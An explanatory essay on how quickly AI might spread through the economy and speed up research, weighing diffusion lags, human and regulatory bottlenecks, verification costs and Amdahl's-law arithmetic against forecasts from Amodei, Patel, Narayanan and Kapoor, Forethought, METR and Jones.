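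The rapid growth in hours of use and in AI revenue fits a short lag better than a long one, but it does not prove that the lag will be short. Factories also took up electric motors quickly, and spending mainly on AI subscriptions resembles the stage when factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts that drove the machines. The same spending would also be consistent with no large productivity gains, if firms find no better way to organise work around AI.

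The executives' latest estimates count somewhat against Acemoglu's. A gain of 0.2 points a year for three years adds up to 0.6%, almost his upper limit for a decade. The comparison is loose because the executives were estimating sales per employee, which can rise without any increase in total factor productivity. Their forecast will be a better test. If AI adds 0.6 points a year until 2029, as they expect, and the most exposed industries gain more than the average, the gap in productivity between those industries and construction and hotels should begin to widen. If the exposed industries are using AI for much of their work by then and the gap has not widened, a short lag will look unlikely, but it will still be hard to tell whether the lag is long or AI has no large effect.

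## Whether AI workers would escape the diffusion lag

Owners, architects and engineers took decades to redesign factories around electric motors. Sufficiently capable AI might do much of the equivalent work itself, including planning new procedures, writing the software and training the staff. If so, the lags of electricity and computers would be a poor guide to how long AI will take to spread.

AI also goes straight into the hands of individuals, with no factory to rebuild first, as the government minister Andrew Leigh noted in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026). That shortens the lag to first adoption. Some writers go further and claim that capable AI would skip most of the later stages too, because a firm could take it on like an employee instead of installing it like a machine.

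### The comparison with skilled immigrants

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues against a long lag by pointing to skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants, who join an economy immediately. He says artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do whatever they do. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), he defines AGI as a system that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, carrying out research and learning new skills, and stresses that no such system exists yet.

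The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes the immigrant comparison in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) and uses it to explain why firms have been slow to adopt today's AI. He calls the usual explanation, slow diffusion, "cope for missing capabilities". Their combined argument runs as follows:

- Skilled immigrants become productive soon after they arrive, although nobody has reorganised the economy for them.
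- They manage this by learning on the job, asking questions and finding ways to be useful.
- AGI could do the same.
- Employers would find AGI easier to take on than a person.
- Employers hire people all the time, so they would take on AGI quickly.
- They have not taken on today's AI in this way, so it must lack abilities that human workers have.

Patel gives several reasons why AGI would be easier to hire than people. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and absorb the skills of the copies already working there. Hiring a person is also risky, because employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones and a poor choice is expensive. A firm that had tested one copy of an AI would know what to expect from the next.

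The claim about immigrants is true of only some of them. A programmer may be useful within weeks of moving abroad, but a surgeon often has to requalify before operating. Immigrants also enter an economy designed for people. They can sign contracts, hold licences and answer for their mistakes in court, and their colleagues have spent their lives judging how far to trust people.

The number of workers added also matters. A company that adds one engineer to a team of twenty can carry on much as before, but if it adds a thousand, it needs new ways to divide up the work, check it and decide what to build. The comparison works best for one AI filling one vacancy, and less well for the millions of fast copies that Amodei describes. Byrnes expects AGI to coordinate better than humans do. If so, the copies could organise themselves, but the firm's customers, suppliers and managers would still have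 to keep up.

Copies of a tested model also share its flaws, so a flaw appears in every department that uses the model, while a bad employee makes mistakes in only one job. A careful firm might therefore test an AI for longer than it would interview a person, and test it again when the developer releases a new version.

### What slow uptake says about today's AI

Patel's main test is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thinks companies would pay trillions for AI that could match them. He wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low, or about one ten-thousandth of those wages. It was closer to one thousandth, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of roughly $30 billion at the end of 2025, which is a thousandth of $30 trillion.

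That is still a huge gap, but revenue can understate what AI is able to do. If an AI could do a $100,000 job for $1,000 of computing, and several companies sold equally good models, competition might push the price close to $1,000. AI could then replace $30 trillion of labour while earning only $300 billion.

Patel has a more direct reason to think that today's models lack an important ability, which he calls continual learning. He describes a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel thinks the reply missed the point, because the laboratory would need another custom model for each new small task. A human assistant picks up such tasks from a few comments. Patel expects AI to need another five to ten years to reach the human level of continual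 learning.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputes how much this matters in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), a reply to an earlier essay by Patel. He thinks that even if models stopped improving, firms would gradually rebuild their work around what the models do well, with transformative results. He adds that human employees are also expensive to train, and that many earn their employers no profit for years. Few firms invest as much in setting up an AI. He considers this sensible while models are improving so fast, and a farmer in the 1920s had the same reason to put off buying a tractor.

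If Mowshowitz is right, some of the slow uptake is a diffusion lag, because existing models could already do work that nobody has set them up to do. Missing abilities can also slow uptake, and evidence of one cause does not rule out the other.

### Unwritten rules

Patel's AI worker learns a company by reading its files, but much of what makes a company function is not in them. In *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025), the management scholar Ethan Mollick describes research by Ruthanne Huising on teams that mapped how their own companies worked. The teams found duplicated work, semi-official ways of getting things done and processes whose output nobody used.

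Mollick's examples are relevant to Patel's essay, though he wrote before it appeared. An AI that had read every document in such a company would know the official procedure but might not know the one people follow. New employees learn the difference by watching and asking. An AI that could not learn this way would lack one of the abilities Patel has in mind, so Mollick's evidence partly supports Patel's argument. But even an excellent learner would need colleagues to find time to explain things, and some lessons come up only once a year, when the company closes its accounts or negotiates with a major customer.

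Mollick also considers the possibility that the mess will not matter. AI researchers have repeatedly found that systems that learn using large amounts of computation beat systems built on human expertise. AlphaZero, for instance, mastered chess by playing against itself. Similarly, a company might define a good sales report, train an AI to produce one and let it work out how to do so within the organisation.

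This seems plausible for sales reports, which a company can grade by the thousand, but less so for a merger or a change of strategy, where there are few examples and managers may disagree for years about whether the result was good.

### Amodei's two exponentials

Patel put the "cope" argument to Amodei in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Amodei agreed that today's systems are not AGI, but he said diffusion was "very real" and would remain so even for powerful AI. He described one fast exponential in what models can do and another, following behind it, in how far they spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast.

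His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which a developer can start using almost at once. Start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does. At the large company, lawyers have to review the contract, and the product has to pass security and compliance checks. Senior managers have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, explain the decision to people two levels below them and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

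More capable AI could shorten many of these steps by drafting the legal review, testing the security and writing the training material. It could not approve the budget unless the company gave it that authority. The remaining delay would mostly be waiting for people to make decisions, which might take months but probably not forty years.

Amodei thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could come one or two years after powerful AI arrives, or perhaps as many as five, though he doubts it will take that long. That range fits the growth rates he considers possible. Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualised revenue. Its revenue would reach $1 trillion in two years if it grew tenfold each year, in about three if it grew fivefold and in just over four if it tripled.

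As the head of a company that sells AI, Amodei has an interest in predicting rapid adoption. But his spending decisions suggest that he takes the lag seriously. He told Patel that Anthropic could not commit to buying $1 trillion of computing per year, starting at the end of 2027, because it would go bankrupt if revenue arrived even a year late.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much longer lag. They call their position "AI as normal technology", meaning that AI will affect society as other powerful general-purpose technologies have. They do not mean that it will be unimportant or that models will soon stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that new breakthroughs should not make people doubt their view, because they expect gradual effects even if capabilities advance rapidly.

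Each stage in their account of how technology spreads, from invention through application (or innovation) to adaptation, has its own speed limit.

| Stage | What happens | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Models gain new abilities | Research that depends on the outside world, not only on better model design |
| Application | Companies turn models into products | Making the product reliable and useful for a particular job |
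| Early adoption | People start using the products | The time users need to learn and to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Organisations, professions and laws change | Agreement among many people, and reform of slow institutions |

Robotics shows the limit on invention. Patel notes that developers have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry, because the robots don't learn as people do. The limit on application comes from what Narayanan calls a big gap between models and products. A model can do well in tests and still be of little use to a customer. To close the gap, OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers. For example, they work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on advice about pesticides.

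Early adoption can be slow even when the product is ready. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hundreds of millions of people had access to them, but fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to distinguish deployment, which is making a product available, from diffusion, which is people using it.

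Their clearest example of slow adaptation is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. Better technology has been available for decades, but it is hard to get governments, airlines and controllers to change a safety system together. In an interview published by O'Reilly, one of the pair says that the speed of adoption depends on how fast people can change their behaviour and how fast the organisations using AI work out new business models.

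They expect the process to take decades mainly because of these later stages. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their original paper, points out that before ChatGPT most people would have considered even decades quite fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that the obstacles exist, but their framework includes no estimate of how long each one lasts. Use of thinking models stayed low for about a year, then rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to them automatically. Air traffic control, by contrast, has resisted change for more than half a century. To conclude from the four speed limits that diffusion will take "decades", one has to assume that most of the economy is more like air traffic control than ChatGPT.

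Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as both a prediction and a prescription. Some of the limits on adoption, such as medical liability, exist because people want them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think many of them should remain. A government that wanted faster adoption could remove some of these limits, and it might do so under strong pressure from foreign competitors.

### Replies from those who expect fast change

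Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, objected that Narayanan and Kapoor had neglected recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. They answered that the obstacles to deployment lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

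Self-improvement matters more to the dispute with Patel because it could supply the missing abilities sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Patel that AI able to do all of a programmer's work would greatly speed up AI research. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Kokotajlo says that an advance that now seems likely in 2032 might arrive within a year of AI reaching that level.

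A reader of Patel's essay suggested that AI might not need to learn as efficiently as a person. Tens of thousands of copies could each gather experience in a different workplace, and the company running them could use all of it to train the next version. Even if the AI needed a thousand times as much experience as a human, it could learn a job sooner. The reader acknowledged that this would not work for skills such as winning a war, because there are not a thousand different wars for the copies to learn from.

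None of these replies shows that firms would change quickly once the AI was good enough. Byrnes's definition of AGI offers a better answer to Narayanan and Kapoor. Their historical cases all involve tools, which have no effect until someone decides to use them. An AI that could found and run a company would not have to wait for an existing company to adopt it, because it would only need customers to buy what it sold.

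### Human bottlenecks and the cost of checking

Cowen's doubts about rapid change rest on human bottlenecks. As intelligence becomes cheap, he argues, progress depends more on whatever is still scarce, such as people's willingness to change and the time regulators need to make a decision. A formula that engineers call Amdahl's law, which Amodei also mentioned to Patel, shows how strong this effect can be:

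overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Here *p* is the share of a project's time that AI can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI does that 80% instantly, the project goes only five times faster, because the remaining 20% still takes people as long as before.

The formula treats the human share as fixed, but a firm can often reduce it. It might require one approval for a project instead of six, or let an AI make any decision worth less than $10,000. This is the kind of reorganisation that took so long with electricity. AI can propose such changes, but people have to agree to give up control.

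The economist Carl Benedikt Frey identifies verification as a bottleneck. AI makes it easy to produce a report, a design or a diagnosis, but someone still has to check that it is right. Suppose a task takes an engineer ten hours, and checking an AI's version takes three. If 30% of the AI's versions are so poor that the engineer has to redo the task, the average time is six hours. A perfect AI would cut the average to three hours, and it would fall further only if the firm trusted the AI enough to stop checking everything.

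That trust requires a track record, which takes much longer to build for some tasks than for others. If an AI handles 3,000 independent cases without a serious error, a firm can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below one in 1,000. A programming team with automatic tests might collect 3,000 results in a day. A bank that used AI to approve ten-year loans would have to wait years to see how many borrowers defaulted, and by then the AI's developer would have replaced the model several times.

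AI could still earn trust fairly quickly, without being perfect, in fields where human errors are common and easy to measure. When a reader argued that the risk of fines and prison would stop people from letting AI do their taxes, Mowshowitz replied that almost nobody with complicated taxes files them entirely correctly now. His own accountants, at a prestigious firm, once forgot his city tax.

### Coding agents as a test

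If capable AI escapes the diffusion lag anywhere, it should be in software, where AI workers probably face the fewest obstacles. Programmers can install an agent themselves, they need no licence, and automatic tests catch many mistakes. Patel adds that the code is a written record of earlier work, so the agent has less need to spend months learning the job.

The adoption of Claude Code also helps separate slow diffusion from missing abilities. A start-up and a large food company can buy the same product on the same day. If the start-up adopts it many months earlier, as Amodei says, the AI's general abilities cannot explain the difference, though the large company's older software may make the agent's work harder. This counts against the strongest form of Patel's argument, in which diffusion lags explain almost nothing. But a gap of months also counts against a lag of decades, at least for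 software. The size of the gap is uncertain because Amodei gave no figures and, according to Census data, large American firms are ahead of small ones in using AI of any kind.

The effect on productivity has lagged further behind. Amodei told Patel that AI was writing at least 90% of the code at Anthropic, but he estimated that it made the company's work only 15 to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. A 20% increase in speed cuts a project's time by about 17%. Most of that time evidently went to tasks other than writing code, such as deciding what to build, testing it and running experiments, as one would expect from Amdahl's law.

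Patel doubted that programmers could judge how much AI helped them. He cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. He also asked why there had not been a large increase in new software. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that the gains had only recently become large enough to matter.

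The study is weak evidence about current agents, which are far more capable than the tools those developers used. Amodei's estimate dates from February 2026 and is probably too low by now. If it was roughly right, the speed-up tripled or quadrupled in six months. No one reported a comparable increase for electric motors. The evidence from software therefore supports Amodei's "fast, but not infinitely fast" better than instant adoption or a lag of decades.

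### New firms built around AI

Even if large companies are slow to change, new ones could take their customers. Electrification spread fastest in growing industries that were building new factories, and a firm that starts with AI likewise has no old procedures to replace. Mollick notes that if AI can learn to produce good work without understanding how existing companies do it, the processes those companies refined over many years may no longer protect them.

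The saving depends on how much of a firm's cost is labour that AI can replace. Suppose an accounting firm has costs of 100, of which 80 go on staff. A new firm that used AI for three-quarters of the staff's work, at negligible cost, could operate for 40. At an airline where staff cost only 30 out of 100, the same change would lower costs to 77.5. The new airline would also have to buy aircraft, while its established rivals had already paid for theirs, so those rivals would be as hard to displace as the old steam mills.

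New firms still need time to grow. If they start with 0.1% of a market and double their share every year, they will have half of it after nine years. If they triple their share every year, they will need between five and six years. Growth would probably take longer in practice, because it usually slows as a firm becomes large. New firms could therefore reduce a lag of decades to several years, but hardly to a few months.

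Part of the delay also moves from the firm to its customers. A hospital that buys its accounting from an AI-run firm can avoid reorganising its own accounts department around AI, but it still has to choose the supplier, transfer its records and trust the results. In Lightcone's *What Surprised Us Most In 2025*, partners at the start-up investor Y Combinator discuss how human and organisational inertia is letting society absorb AI more gradually. They invest in AI start-ups and so have reason to hope for faster change, which makes the observation more credible.

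### Where new firms cannot easily enter

New firms can compete with outdated ones only where the law allows it. Nobody can open a rival air traffic control service over New York, even though the existing one is out of date. Medicine is more open, but Narayanan and Kapoor write that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation overlap to restrain careless use of AI. They cite a survey in which a majority of American doctors used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Those figures predate much better models, so they are evidence of doctors' caution at the time, not of a permanent limit.

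A new medical firm could hire licensed doctors to approve the AI's work. If a doctor normally spends 20 minutes on a case and can responsibly review an AI's diagnosis in five, she can handle 96 cases in an eight-hour day instead of 24. Patients would gain a great deal from this fourfold increase, but however good the AI became, the firm could not handle many more cases per doctor unless regulators allowed some diagnoses without a doctor's approval.

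Liability can favour established firms even where no licence is required. A new engineering company run by AI may have too little money to pay for a collapsed bridge, so its clients will want it to carry insurance. Insurers will want evidence of how often the company's designs fail, which a new company cannot provide. A large, established company can use the same AI and cover the risk itself, so in such fields AI may spread fastest through incumbents, even though they are slow to change.

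Physical assets set a different kind of limit. Byrnes expects AGI to operate robots remotely and eventually to build factories that build more factories. He points out that cyanobacteria, which are in effect tiny solar-powered factories, can copy themselves in a day. A reader commented on his post that scarce resources could hold back growth. Byrnes answered that people or AGIs would redesign products around any scarce component, and that solar panels and open land are plentiful and permits for off-grid sites are easy to get. The reader replied that chips and electricity could still be a constraint, because redesigning large parts of the AI supply chain would probably require many sequential steps.

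Bacteria show that rapid self-copying is physically possible, but they build themselves from simple chemicals, while a chip factory needs thousands of specialised parts from other factories. Until machines can make most of those parts, an AI-run steel or electricity company will have to wait for the same furnaces, transformers and building permits as its competitors.

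## What it means to compress a century of research into a decade

Compressing a century of progress into a decade first requires AI to speed up research itself, apart from how quickly the results are adopted. Amodei bases his case for this on the marginal returns to intelligence, an idea he borrows from economics, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. Just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from extra pilots, a laboratory whose experiments take months may gain little from extra ideas.

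He lists five things that can hold progress back when intelligence is plentiful:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so far more computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
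- People impose constraints through laws, habits and fears, which have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight even though both work.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects AI to eventually get around some of these limits. For example, it might develop cell experiments that replace slower experiments on live animals.

### Why tenfold and not a hundredfold

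Amodei's estimate for biology starts from his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field. His examples include CRISPR, a gene-editing method, and optogenetics, which lets scientists make a neuron fire by shining light on it.

He gives several reasons to think that greater intelligence could produce such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few researchers often make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. Successful projects were often cheap or began as afterthoughts, so money was probably not the main constraint. Many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists, for example, had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so millions of AI copies could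 pursue many at once. The AI he has in mind would choose the experiments and direct robots or human technicians to carry them out, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students.

These reasons are suggestive, but some have other explanations. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money and better students, which makes a second more likely. The CRISPR delay also looks more avoidable in hindsight than it was. Biologists first had to learn that the repeated sequences belonged to a bacterial immune system. They worked this out by matching sequences with viral genes, which required much larger databases than anyone had in the 1980s. A shortage of data, one of the limiting factors Amodei himself lists, therefore caused at least part of the 25-year delay.

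The tenfold figure also depends on whether the rest of biology speeds up. If major discoveries drove half of all progress and came ten times as often, while the other half kept its old pace, the field would advance only 5.5 times as fast, and a century of progress would take about 18 years. Amodei argues that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries.

He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of biology in a single year. Experiments take time, and scientists must repeat them a minimum number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. If a line of research needs five rounds of four-month animal experiments, it takes at least 20 months, however clever the researcher is.

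Yet Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, an average of 100 to 200 years' worth per year. The two positions are compatible because many lines of research can run in parallel. His limit applies to how soon any one line can finish, and he sets no firm ceiling on how many can finish in the same year.

Amodei applies similar reasoning to AI that designs better AI, which he thinks will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because other factors will determine how fast science advances. A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks cannot be sped up or avoided. The criticism is fair, since Amodei gives rough times for experiments and drug trials but does not establish how far AI could shorten them. However, this uncertainty is a poor reason to expect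 that AI could shorten them without limit.

### Forethought's calculation

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion by adding up research effort across all fields, whereas Amodei argues from the history of biology. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. When Forethought made its estimate, the number of AI systems of a given ability that developers could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because running costs were falling tenfold a year and available computing power was growing 2.5-fold. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort should therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

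Progress grows more slowly than research effort because scientists tend to make the easier discoveries first, and researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. After allowing for both effects, Forethought calculates that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched human effort. Over ten years it would grow by a factor of about ten million, enough to produce progress that would take more than 300 years at the current rate.

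To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, Forethought rounds the 600 up to 1,000 and multiplies it by ten. The resulting 10,000-fold increase is still only a thousandth of the increase in the conservative scenario. Forethought concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

The allowance for experiments is the weakest step, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for physical delays. AI could make up for some of the delay by designing better experiments, reusing old data and replacing some laboratory work with simulations, and companies would have strong reasons to build more equipment. But if a treatment needs a two-year test, that test may still take two years even with 10,000 times as much thinking.

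Forethought also replies that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest ones cannot hold it back. It expects the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development. If half of all research went 20 times as fast and the other half kept its present pace, the average speed-up would be 10.5 times. But if medicine were in the slow half, patients would see an ordinary decade of new treatments. Forethought's forecast could come true even if Amodei's did not.

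### How fast discovery was in 2026

Mathematics has provided the most striking evidence so far. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than the one OpenAI had released in September.

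People still did part of the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting with a simpler area of mathematics and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end.

These results show that AI can contribute original ideas to the hardest problems in a field. They are weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because nobody knows when mathematicians would have found the proofs without AI.

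OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers more routine work, the research tasks that the company's own staff hand to AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

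The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring model training and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

Even a 46% success rate implies a fairly modest speed-up. If research consisted entirely of such tasks, and agents finished the successful ones instantly but saved no time on the rest, the work would go about 1.9 times as fast. The time agents spent running rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, but running time is not a measure of useful results.

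METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides the best outside estimate of the overall effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

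AI research falls between mathematics and biology because it depends on experiments but can run them on computers. If it has only about doubled in speed, laboratory biology has probably sped up less. However, Amodei's forecast starts from powerful AI, not the models of 2026, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

### Why mathematics may not stand for laboratory science

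A written proof contains all the evidence anyone needs to judge it, so computers could check 17 million lines in about a day. No program can check in a day whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease, because the answer depends on what happens to patients over months or years. Biological measurements are also noisy. Amodei, who used to collect data on proteins, notes that even large datasets may not show which type of cell a protein came from.

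Fast checking also makes AI easier to train, because a developer can give a model millions of mathematical problems and have software mark every answer. In early 2026 Amodei told Patel that he was very confident about AI's prospects on tasks with checkable answers. He had slightly more doubt about other tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, though he thinks skills already carry over to them from checkable tasks. His forecast for biology depends on discoveries like CRISPR, which are among the tasks he was less sure about.

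Even in mathematics, people have struggled to absorb what AI produces. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to make a readable version of the Riemann proof, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results on 6 October and had to withdraw three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revise fourteen others. Mathematicians can use Lean to hand much of this checking to computers, but a biologist who received hundreds of AI-written theories would need to test them in a laboratory.

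Some biology resembles mathematics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which has produced more than 200 million predictions. In some ways, this replaced millions of years of researchers' work. But a company cannot tell from a protein's shape whether a drug that blocks the protein will help a patient.

### The arithmetic of one project

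Suppose a hypothetical treatment takes four years of research and six years of testing. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the research takes 0.4 years and the whole project takes 6.4 years instead of 10. Making the research a hundred times as fast would save only about four more months. Even instant research would leave six years of testing, so speeding up research alone could make the project at most about 1.7 times as fast.

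If testing also falls to one year, the project takes 1.4 years and goes about seven times as fast. The general formula is Amdahl's law with a separate speed-up for each stage:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*p*₁/*s*₁ + *p*₂/*s*₂ + …)

Each *p* is now one stage's share of the original time, and each *s* is that stage's speed-up. In the last example, research took 40% of the time and became ten times as fast, while testing took 60% and became six times as fast. The overall speed-up is 1 / (0.04 + 0.10), or about 7.1.

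By the same formula, halving the testing time, with no help from AI in research, would cut the project from ten years to seven, almost as much as a tenfold speedup in research would. Once AI has sped up the research, testing takes 94% of the remaining time, so nearly all further gains have to come from faster testing.

### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones applies similar logic to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat every task in production as a potential weak link. Leaving out some details, their formula is:

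*Y* = (*Y*₁^−*k* + *Y*₂^−*k* + …)^(−1/*k*), where *k* = (1 − *σ*)/*σ*

*Y* is total output and *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume it is below one, so total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task. When *σ* is 0.5, *k* is 1 and the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law.

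Suppose two tasks each produce one unit of output. If AI makes the output of the first task infinite, total output doubles when *σ* is 0.5. It rises by only 19% when *σ* is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes to Jones. Total output can rise further if people can move from the first task to the second, but this doesn't help if the second task is growing a cell culture, which extra people can't speed up.

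Jones and Tonetti use this structure for the production of ideas as well as goods. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023, even with the same improvements in machines. Most of the gain therefore came from giving machines more tasks. If research works the same way, making AI even better at mathematics will add less to progress than teaching it to run a laboratory.

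In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, AI continues past patterns of automation, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second simulation, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a method they call "heroic".

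Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists' forecasts differ from those of AI companies largely because the two groups disagree about weak links, the tasks that hold production back. Bayesian Investor, for example, objects to Jones's expectation that automation will continue at roughly its historical rate of 2% a year. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, people will still do half of them after 35 years. A sufficiently general AI might take over most of them much sooner, and a task stops holding production back once machines can do it cheaply.

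Choosing what to study is an example of a weak link that might disappear. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. OpenAI's researchers also criticised their agents' judgement, and when they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

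If AI does take over the choice of hypotheses, waiting times will increasingly limit the pace of biological research. Automation can remove a shortage of skilled labour, but researchers studying ageing will still have to wait for animals to age unless they find a faster substitute.

### The arithmetic of many projects

Slow projects do not necessarily prevent a century of research from fitting into a decade, because projects can overlap. The outcome depends on whether discoveries face a fixed delay or a capacity limit before they can be used. A fixed delay holds up each discovery for a set time, however many others are waiting. A capacity limit restricts how many discoveries institutions can test, approve or adopt in a year.

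Suppose scientists normally make one major discovery a year, or 100 in a century, and each takes 30 years to come into use. With AI, they make all 100 in the first ten years. The table shows when these discoveries would come into use under different conditions. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Pace of discovery | Delay for each discovery | Most that institutions can take on per year | When the 100 discoveries reach use |
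|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30 years | 1 | Years 30–130 |
| Ten times normal | 30 years | No limit | Years 30–40 |
| Ten times normal | 30 years | 1 | Years 30–130 |
| Ten times normal | 30 years | 2 | Years 30–80 |
| Ten times normal | 15 years | 1 | Years 15–115 |
| Ten times normal | 30 years | 10 | Years 30–40 |

With a fixed 30-year delay between research and use, and no capacity limit, the compression would still happen, but 30 years later. Until then, people would see only the results of earlier research, arriving at the usual pace. They would then see a century of new technology in ten years.

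If the capacity to put discoveries into use stays at its normal level, AI does not compress their adoption at all. Discoveries reach use in years 30 to 130, just as they would have without AI, and one made in year 10 may wait 90 years before the 30-year process starts. Doubling capacity shortens the period over which discoveries reach use from 100 years to 50. Halving the delay brings each discovery into use 15 years earlier, but their arrival is still spread over a century. Adoption is compressed tenfold only if capacity also grows tenfold.

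The general rule for when the last discovery reaches use is:

final year = *D* + the larger of *T* and *N*/*c*

Scientists make *N* discoveries in *T* years, institutions can take on *c* discoveries a year, and each discovery has a delay of *D*. Faster research shortens *T*, but institutions need at least *N*/*c* years to take on all the discoveries. Once *T* is below *N*/*c*, shortening it further does not help them finish sooner.

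Institutions' capacity to take on discoveries can grow over the century. If it starts at one discovery a year and grows by 7% annually, doubling roughly every ten years, institutions can take on all 100 in about 31 years, and the discoveries reach use in years 30 to 61. This compresses the century about threefold.

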